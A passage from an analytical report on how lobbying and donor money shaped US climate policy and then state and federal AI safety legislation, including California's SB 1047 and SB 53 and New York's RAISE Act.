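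Meng and Rode suggest that sponsors could weaken opposition by giving more free permits to the companies likely to lose, but companies would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses. The Waxman-Markey bill had already taken a similar approach and would have given away 60% of all permits over its lifetime.

### Pressure on Republicans

Buying off companies would have done little to sway Republican primary voters, whom the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol considers more important. Her 2013 report, *Naming the Problem*, argues that reformers bargained with business leaders for years while the Republican Party became impossible to win over. The Rockefeller Family Fund, itself a foundation, commissioned this report on why foundations had failed, according to the Scholars Strategy Network.

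Skocpol uses scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 by their votes. The average Democrat outscored the average Republican by 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. More than three-quarters of the increase in this gap had happened by 2000, before Brulle's records of foundation money begin in 2003. Conservative think tanks were already active in the 1990s, and the number of sceptical books rose as the gap widened, but Skocpol accepts that this doesn't prove the books influenced anyone. Ordinary Republican voters changed much less than their representatives in those years.

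In her account, the Tea Party then made compromise politically dangerous for Republicans still open to it. About 900 local groups met regularly. Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks used wealthy donors' money to encourage the protests, and political committees paid for primary challenges. John McCain, who had sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005, faced a challenger from the right in 2010 and did not help the new bill.

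The timing supports only part of this. Skocpol emphasizes Mike Castle, a Delaware Republican who had supported cap and trade, but he lost his Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate in September 2010, two months after the Senate had given up on climate legislation. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah lost his party's nomination in May, early enough to frighten his colleagues. McCain had begun to retreat on climate well before either defeat. His environmental scores for 2007 to 2009 were lower than those of his party's leaders, and the Tea Party formed only in February 2009.

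The donors' influence is also hard to separate from the volunteers'. Americans for Prosperity could hire organisers and buy advertisements, but local members ran their own meetings and had their own reasons to dislike Obama. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agrees with her that the radicalisation of conservatives was the root of the problem, and argues that business no longer had the most influence in the Republican Party. If so, corporate lobbying figures would leave out much of the pressure on Republicans.

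The connection between money and policy is clearer after the 2010 elections. Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican who had called climate change a serious problem, wanted to chair the House committee on energy. He disowned his earlier statements and joined Americans for Prosperity in lawsuits to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating greenhouse gases. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) cites a later study by Gao and Huang, which found that members of Congress who received large contributions from carbon-emitting companies were more likely to cast climate-sceptic votes. However, the companies may have given to legislators who already agreed with them.

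Skocpol contrasts the climate campaign with the one for Obama's health-care law, whose supporters had built a network of unions and local groups that could respond to the protesters. Climate reformers had put most of their effort into bargaining with companies and buying advertisements, and their field campaign was only starting when the protests began in the summer of 2009. But the health network's main demand, a government-run insurance plan, was not in the final law, so it isn't clear how much the network helped get the law passed.

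### Doubt about the science

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007. A broader index of public concern, which Brulle built with Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, peaked in mid-2007 and then fell sharply.

Skocpol thinks television helped turn opinion. Drawing on research by the political scientist Frederick Mayer, she says Fox News changed its coverage in February 2007, when the United Nations climate panel published a major report. Fox covered the report neutrally on the first evening, then began to present climate science as a hoax or a left-wing cause. It ran 190 segments on climate that year, up from 39 in 2006. Republicans became markedly more sceptical at about the same time.

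One can trace a little of this to the think tanks. On 7 February, for example, a spokesman for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, appeared on Fox to attack Al Gore. But Fox is a commercial business and did not need a grant to choose its guests or its line. Brulle and his two colleagues also found that media coverage had no separate effect on public concern. In their results, politicians' statements and votes had the largest effect, while the weak economy and the wars had modest ones. Sceptical think tanks may therefore have influenced the public mostly by giving politicians arguments to repeat.

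This probably did not decide the vote on the bill. Opponents mainly told the public that the bill would raise taxes and destroy jobs, which a voter could believe without doubting the science. Scepticism seems to have become more important afterwards, as a test of party loyalty. Of 20 serious Republican challengers for the Senate in 2010, 19 called the science inconclusive or wrong.

### The recession and the 60-vote rule

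Skocpol reasonably concludes that the recession, which many environmentalists blamed, did not stop the Waxman-Markey bill on its own. The House passed the bill in the middle of the slump, and Congress passed the health-care law nine months later. The recession did push climate down the public's list of priorities and make any rise in energy prices harder to defend.

Her comparison is weaker on the Senate's rules. All 60 senators who voted for the health-care bill in December 2009 were Democrats or independents allied with them. The climate bill could not have relied on the same 60, because Democrats from coal and oil states were going to oppose it. In the House, 44 of 255 Democrats (17%) had voted against it. If the same share of Democratic senators had opposed it after the party fell to 59 seats in early 2010, the bill would have had 49 Democratic votes and needed 11 Republicans to reach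 60, or one or two under simple majority rule.

Meng writes that Democrats were a handful of votes short. Skocpol thinks no version could have come close to 60, and earlier votes support her view, since McCain's own bills received 43 votes in 2003 and 38 in 2005. Lobbying that persuaded two senators could have decided the result if the bill was two votes short, but would hardly have mattered if it was ten short. The 60-vote rule also favoured opponents, because they needed to hold only 41 senators.

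### What the foundations paid for next

Foundations had some control over how they spent their own money, regardless of the Senate's rules. In an interview Skocpol quotes, Brulle said that environmentalists had spent considerably more than their opponents over the years, but hardly any of it on politics or culture. He said "the nature of the spending" made the difference.

Nisbet examined whether foundations had changed their approach after the bill failed. He collected records of 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. That is about $111 million a year, close to the rate before the bill failed, though the records for several foundations were incomplete. He reported that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but his figures, $230.4 million out of $556.7 million, give 41%.

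The foundations had largely stopped funding carbon pricing, the policy that had failed. Grants to promote a carbon tax or cap and trade came to about $740,000 in five years, compared with $140.3 million for renewable energy and efficiency and $69.4 million for limiting fossil fuels, including $42 million against coal. Some of this spending may have had an effect without action by Congress. The Sierra Club, for instance, used grants from Michael Bloomberg's foundation and the MacArthur Foundation to fight coal plants one by one. Cheap natural gas was also making old plants unprofitable, so it is hard to say how many closures the campaign caused.

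Critics had asked for more popular organising, and foundations spent $23.3 million to mobilise the public on climate, though mostly through large national groups. Grants for reaching conservatives and Republicans, who had blocked the bill, came to only about $2 million, or 0.4% of the total. No grant promoted nuclear power, which many conservatives favoured, and only $1.3 million went to capturing carbon dioxide from power plants.

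Some of the analysts Nisbet reviews argued that ruling out these technologies had sharpened the partisan divide and made compromise harder. The Republican senator Lindsey Graham's decision to join the Senate's cap-and-trade effort gives their argument some support. According to Meng, he joined in November 2009 on the understanding that the bill would also support nuclear power and offshore drilling. But he withdrew the following April, and according to Skocpol no Republican senator supported any version in the end. Nisbet himself suggests that some foundations reconsider their opposition to nuclear power. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* notes that the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which funded Nisbet's research, had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that promotes nuclear power.

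At least one of these foundations overestimated its opponents' campaign money. The MacArthur Foundation's *Climate Solutions Big Bet 2018 Annual Report* (2018) described the groups in Brulle's first study as taking in almost a billion dollars a year to sway opinion on climate and other issues, but that figure was their total income. A foundation that mistook it for campaign money might conclude that it needed far more money itself, when the less expensive response was to spend differently.

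### The 2022 law and its partial repeal

Congress passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and subsidies for clean energy, electric cars and factories, but set no cap on emissions. No Republican voted for it. Democrats used budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. In April 2009 the Senate, including many Democrats, had voted against using that procedure for cap and trade.

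Senate Democrats passed a climate law in 2022 with 50 seats, after failing to pass one in 2010 with 59. The climate countermovement still existed in 2022, which suggests that the number of votes required mattered a great deal. But the policies also differed. Companies have a reason to defend a subsidy, while many of them have a reason to fight a cap, so the voting rule can't explain the whole difference.

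Republicans used the same procedure in July 2025 to repeal much of the law, and the vice-president again broke a tie. They ended the credits for buying electric cars and began closing those for wind and solar power, but kept the credit for capturing carbon dioxide. Many of the factories that the subsidies had attracted were in Republican districts, but this gave the law only part of the protection one might expect from Meng and Rode's advice to compensate likely opponents.

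The Heritage Foundation, one of the largest recipients of the grants that Brulle's team traced, had called for the repeal in its 2023 policy book for the next Republican president. One version of the proposal therefore came from a funded organisation, but that doesn't show that Heritage caused the repeal. Every Republican in Congress had opposed the law in 2022, Trump had campaigned against it, and the party wanted the savings to help pay for tax cuts.

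### The Energy Department's report and the endangerment finding

After cap and trade failed, climate policy depended on the EPA. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and in 2009 the agency found that they endangered public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for limits on emissions from vehicles. A later administration could undo such rules without a vote in Congress, and Meng notes that this made it easier for Trump to dismantle Obama's limits on power plants in his first term.

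In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, five scientists and economists known for disputing mainstream conclusions on climate. They argued that warming would do less economic damage than commonly believed. The EPA cited the report that same month when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding. More than 85 climate scientists answered the report with a long rebuttal.

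Some of the five had ties to funded think tanks. Koonin was a fellow at the Hoover Institution, another of the three largest recipients in the count by Brulle's team, and McKitrick was a fellow at the Fraser Institute in Canada. Such positions help keep contrarians in public view until a sympathetic government recruits them. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright, formerly the head of a fracking company, chose the five, and his department published their report. Any influence the donors had on the report therefore depended on an election and an appointment, and public records can't show how much the earlier grants contributed.

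The report also mattered less than it first seemed to. The EPA completed the repeal on legal grounds on 12 February 2026, ending all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency argued that the Clean Air Act did not authorise vehicle standards meant to address global climate change, relying partly on two recent Supreme Court rulings that had narrowed agencies' powers.

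The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) is by a lawyer who once drafted a brief making that argument for the Cato Institute, a think tank. The lawyer still sympathises with the argument but thinks it will fail, because the Supreme Court rejected it in 2007 and said in one of the recent rulings that its earlier interpretations of statutes still stand. George W. Bush's administration had argued in 2007 that Congress never gave the EPA this power, so Cato at most helped sustain an existing argument. Heritage's 2023 book had also asked for the finding to be revisited.

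The oil industry probably did not sponsor the repeal of the finding. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, reports that the American Petroleum Institute and other major industry groups had not fought for repeal. They feared that states would respond with differing laws and that companies would face more lawsuits. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who had advised Obama on climate, thought that industry wanted a weak EPA that still had some authority over greenhouse gases.

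Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued over the repeal on 18 February 2026, and a coalition of 24 states and many local governments followed on 19 March. Both cases are before the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments, as Menton (2026) complains in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*. One motion asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case went on. By 15 August the court had still not scheduled the main briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website that opposes climate regulation and accuses the court of stalling.

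The case may well reach the Supreme Court. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority still serves, but three of the four dissenters do, and three more conservatives have joined them. If the Court upholds the agency's reading of the Clean Air Act, only Congress could restore the agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases. If the case is still pending in January 2029, a new president could try to reverse the repeal.

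## The first fights over AI safety law, 2023 to 2024

When Congress began to discuss AI laws in 2023, Open Philanthropy was already paying some of the people who would advise on them. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that it had effectively created the year before. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

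Some of these fellows worked in the offices that would draft the laws, whereas the climate foundations had mostly paid for experts outside government. Critics saw this as a form of lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest. Fortune (2023) noted that Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New American, the AI researcher Deborah Raji thought that the network wanted a licensing system that only a few large companies could satisfy.

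Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But a funder can still influence policy by deciding that Congress needs more people who work on AI.

The best evidence that the network had any effect concerns RAND, a research organisation whose head, Jason Matheny, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. Like the Global Climate Coalition's boast about 1993, this was an organisation claiming credit for a government's decision. Congress passed no AI safety law in 2023 or 2024, so if the fellows were a lobby for one, they failed.

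### Bootleggers and Baptists

Investors who wanted hardly any regulation made a complaint about large companies similar to Raji's. In *AI will save the world*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) divided the people calling for AI rules into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". He was comparing them to supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol (Fortune, 2023). Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers because they could get rich selling it illegally. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are companies that expect regulation to keep out their competitors. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

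The economics behind this are sound enough, since a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. If a law required every AI developer to pay $3 million a year for a safety audit, a company with $3 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a company with $6 million would spend half.

But legislators can exempt small companies, and the argument also implies that large companies will want the law. Most of them didn't want the safety bill that California considered in 2024. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no large technology company had publicly supported it, and that all the leading ones were either lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, fought the bill even though it owned a stake in OpenAI and so stood to gain from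 rules that sheltered the leading AI companies.

This doesn't fully refute the argument. A company might fight a bill that makes it liable for harm and still welcome a licensing system. Anthropic at first lobbied to weaken the California bill, then supported it after the legislature made some of the changes the company wanted, much as companies had bargained over cap and trade in 2009.

### What SB 1047 required

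Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The only other models it covered were those made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The American Prospect reported that $100 million was more than the estimated cost of any known model.

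Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

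The bill also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and protected employees who reported dangers. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty, in addition to any damages, of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat.

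### Who backed it and who fought it

The most detailed account from the supporters' side is Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post that relies on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill. Three organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety, led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, which presumably supplied technical expertise; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that contributed a plan for a public computing centre. Elon Musk, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it.

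Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to the bill, reported that July that Hendrycks, one of the bill's sponsors, had co-founded a company selling AI safety compliance. The bill would presumably have brought the company customers, so he may have stood to profit from it. After opponents criticized him for this, he gave away about $20 million in shares, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, organised a protest letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Google, Meta, OpenAI and trade associations such as the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce also objected. Some academics opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who also ran an AI startup.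 Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, opposed it as well, so there were Democrats on both sides of the dispute.

### The opponents' claims and the text

Y Combinator's letter said that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". According to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), the signatories based this on a rule requiring developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been perjury. A developer who lied to the state could have gone to prison, so Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was more accurate when it warned of jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities". The legislature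 replaced the perjury clause with civil liability before passing the bill, so that warning no longer applied either.

Some academics at the California Institute of Technology said the bill would require developers to rule out every dangerous use of a model, which they thought virtually impossible. The bill then required "reasonable assurance", which under its text did not mean certainty. The final version required "reasonable care", a standard with centuries of case law behind it.

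The $100 million threshold weakened the claim that the bill would crush small companies. An early draft had set the threshold by computing power alone, which was a flaw because computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price halved every two years, a company could buy that much computing for $12.5 million by 2030. Adding the cost test fixed this. Small companies could still have suffered indirectly, because many build their products on models that larger companies give away.

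The shutdown rule was part of the concern about open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and alter the model. A developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer. Li argued that the rule would therefore destroy open-source AI. Lofgren warned, in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, that it would ruin the businesses built around such models. The wording was ambiguous until August, when the legislature limited the rule to models "controlled by a developer".

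But opponents of the bill had a better argument about open models, which the amendment did not resolve. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent others from using their models, or altered copies of them, to cause a catastrophe. Brookings notes that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that publishing a dangerous model was careless, and a company that feared such a verdict might stop publishing its models. Brookings replies that ordinary negligence law may already impose a similar duty, in which case the bill would have added less legal risk than it seemed to.

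The final text was also oddly drafted on this point. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, but the changes people worried about cost almost nothing.

In a letter of 15 August quoted by Roll Call (2024), members of Congress argued that methods for reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected known harms such as faked images. The first claim is a judgement about the state of the science, so nothing in the bill's text refutes it. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, said that many leading companies had already promised the White House to do similar tests voluntarily. But a company can keep such a promise with whatever tests it has, whereas under a law a court could later find those tests inadequate.

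OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, predicted in a letter reported by MPR News (2024) that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. The bill would still have applied to companies that moved away but kept doing business in the state.

### What the amendments gave away

Opponents won substantial concessions before the bill reached the governor. The legislature dropped the perjury clause, relaxed the standard of care, and replaced a planned regulatory division with a smaller board. At Anthropic's request, it also restricted the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. Brookings calls this the most significant amendment and says that the state could no longer sue over careless practices alone. The final text seems to leave the attorney general slightly more power than that, because it ties the largest penalties to harm or an imminent threat but allows a court order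 against any violation. The scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the bill had become mainly symbolic.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Most legislators had voted for a bill that the state's largest industry was fighting, but overriding a veto would have required 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly.

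### What the lobbying reports show

Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California from January to June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but that money covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. Google reported spending $10.7 million from July to September alone, nearly 90 times what it spent in the same months of 2023. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reported that Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism.

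Very little of that can have gone on AI. CalMatters (2024) found that Google sent $9.75 million of its third-quarter spending through two other organisations, $2.75 million through the California Taxpayers Association and the rest through the Computer and Communications Industry Association. Both ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large technology companies pay for news. That left about $950,000 for everything else, and Google had lobbied on more than 30 bills. Wiener, who had reason to complain, said that Google's lobbying on his bill was "not a tidal wave of activity" and seemed to happen mostly online.

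Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the same quarter. If both companies had put everything except the $9.75 million into fighting SB 1047, they would have spent about $1.3 million on it in the three months when the bill was decided. Spending by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and the trade associations would add to that. But adding a trade association's total to its members' would count some money twice, because when Google paid one to lobby, both had to report the payment. California also doesn't require lobbyists to disclose which offices they met or which bills each of them worked on (CalMatters, 2025).

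CalMatters calculated that companies got the outcome they wanted about 60% of the time, while two large unions that spent a little over $3 million each did so nearly 70% of the time. These rates are weak evidence of influence, since an organisation can raise its rate by supporting bills that are bound to pass. CalMatters also counted a bill as a success for its supporters once it passed the legislature, even if the governor vetoed it. Google was therefore counted as losing on SB 1047, which it opposed and the governor vetoed.

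### Four polls with four wordings

Both sides said the public agreed with them. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described SB 1047's aims and duties and offered no argument against it. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from an institute that campaigns for AI regulation, gave arguments from both sides. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), conducted for the California Chamber of Commerce, gave only arguments against the bill. AIPI and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, agreed on the questions for AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

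| Poll, 2024 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | None against | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Only against | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Both sides, jointly worded | 62% | 25% |

In its question, the Chamber said that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The sum was about right for a covered developer, since 10% to 30% of $100 million is $10 million to $30 million, but a company that spends $100 million on one model is not small. The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language.

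Many respondents had probably never heard of the bill before the pollster described it, so a 49-point swing between two descriptions is not very surprising. The joint poll is the most trustworthy of the four because each side could reject wording slanted towards the other. Even in that poll, support fell to 48%, with 33% against, once respondents heard who was on each side. Californians leaned towards the bill, but their support was hardly strong enough to make a veto dangerous for the governor.

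### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised it for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI was developing.

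Astral Codex Ten calls the first reason insincere, because opponents had spent months demanding that the bill exempt smaller models. A modest model trained on biological data could be dangerous, but that is a reason to pass a second law for small models, not to reject the one for large models. The second reason reflects a real disagreement. Regulating by use makes sense for hiring software, but it would miss someone who wants a model's help with a weapon, because that person will not register as a high-risk user.

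Newsom rejected two common industry arguments. He wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes the veto to a pressure campaign by the technology industry. KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied the governor's office heavily while Newsom was deciding. According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. Astral Codex Ten adds that the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, apparently lobbied against the bill. Shortly before the veto, Newsom said that the decision on such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was".

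Newsom had also sympathised with the industry for decades. The Los Angeles Times reports that Google's founders were invited to his wedding in 2008, and that the chief executive of the software company Salesforce is godfather to his eldest child. He might have vetoed the bill without any lobbying, and his donors may have supported him because they already knew his views. Yet he did not always side with the industry. In 2024 he signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children that the industry's trade associations had opposed, and Fortune (2024) counts 17 AI bills that he signed in the weeks around the veto.

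The industry's influence is easier to establish for the amendments than for the veto, because one can match a company's request with a change in the text. The only evidence for the veto is that Governor Newsom heard from both sides and chose the one he was already closer to. Access probably mattered more than money, since the sums in the public filings were small for a state where organisations spent $540 million on lobbying that year. Opposition from Democrats in Congress may also have mattered, because it let Newsom reject the bill without breaking with his party.

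On the day Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that experts including Li would help the state develop safeguards. In 2025, Wiener introduced a narrower bill.

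## Industry lobbying against state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 stopped one state bill, but legislators across the states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) attributes these figures to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade association that had run advertisements in California with Google's money in 2024. Companies that disliked such laws fought them one at a time and also asked Congress to override them all. Congress had not passed an override by the start of December 2026.

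### The ten-year moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the first attempt to block state AI laws in May 2025, as part of a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Supporters chose budget reconciliation, the procedure the Senate had used to pass the 2022 climate law. Reconciliation bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive federal broadband money.

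AI companies disagreed about preemption from the start. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to give companies relief from state laws if they volunteered to work with the federal government, arguing that differing state rules would help Chinese competitors. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt when the technology was changing so fast.

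The most important resistance came from Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July.

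The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clear he had lost, and presumably other supporters did the same. Still, the procedure required only 50 senators and the vice-president, and the industry could not hold 50 senators even with a friendly president and committee chairman.

### The case for one rulebook

The industry's main argument is the cost of obeying 50 sets of rules. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If the extra revenue were half as large, the total would fall to about $320 billion, and if state laws hardly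 slowed adoption, nearly all of it would disappear.

The count of 1,134 bills also overstates the burden, because companies only have to comply with bills that pass, and about one in nine did. Not every law applies to every company, either. A law on political deepfakes, for example, imposes no requirements on a company that makes accounting software.

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a better example at a debate on 1 December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require a company to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it would need to do so. A company subject to both kinds of law can't comply just by following the strictest rule. But his example concerns children's use of the internet. The main state laws on advanced AI mostly require the same things, namely a published safety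 plan and reports of dangerous incidents. If one state allows 15 days for a report and another allows three, a company that always reports within three days complies with both.

Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. That is plausible for laws on hiring software, which thousands of companies use, but much less so for laws whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

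The argument about China has a similar gap. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on developing AI would make America lose its edge over China, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). A duty to publish a safety plan is much less restrictive than a moratorium on development, and nobody has shown that it slows a company down noticeably. The administration also did not always put the race with China first. In December 2025, the month Trump ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

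Opponents of preemption answer that Congress has had years to write a national standard and hasn't done so. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told NPR that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah acted. The issue divided Republicans partly because many of them want less regulation of business but also distrust technology companies and usually prefer to leave such matters to the states.

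### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2025, California passed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. The experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047, including Fei-Fei Li, recommended in June that the state focus on transparency. Scott Wiener then expanded his bill to follow that recommendation, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their safety tests when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who disclose dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model or require developers to be able to shut one down. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a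 small fraction of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a large new model.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer a federal standard. The company gave up little by endorsing the bill, because it already published a safety plan and tests of its models, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The law therefore mainly made an existing practice mandatory, including for competitors that might otherwise drop it under pressure.

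OpenAI did not back the bill. It urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed up to similar European or federal ones. The final law adopts a limited version of this idea by letting the state accept a federal incident reporting system in place of its own. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed the bill. The legislature removed an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits from 2030.

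New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Technology trade associations asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December, but only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
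|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100m on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500m | Revenue above $500m |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m |

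The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, the only provision that could have blocked a product's release, and cut the penalties by 90 percent. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and gained an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it after the governor signed it, and said they still wanted a federal law.

Hochul's changes helped the companies but also weakened their argument against a patchwork of state laws. Two of the largest states now had nearly the same rules, and the companies had to follow California's anyway.

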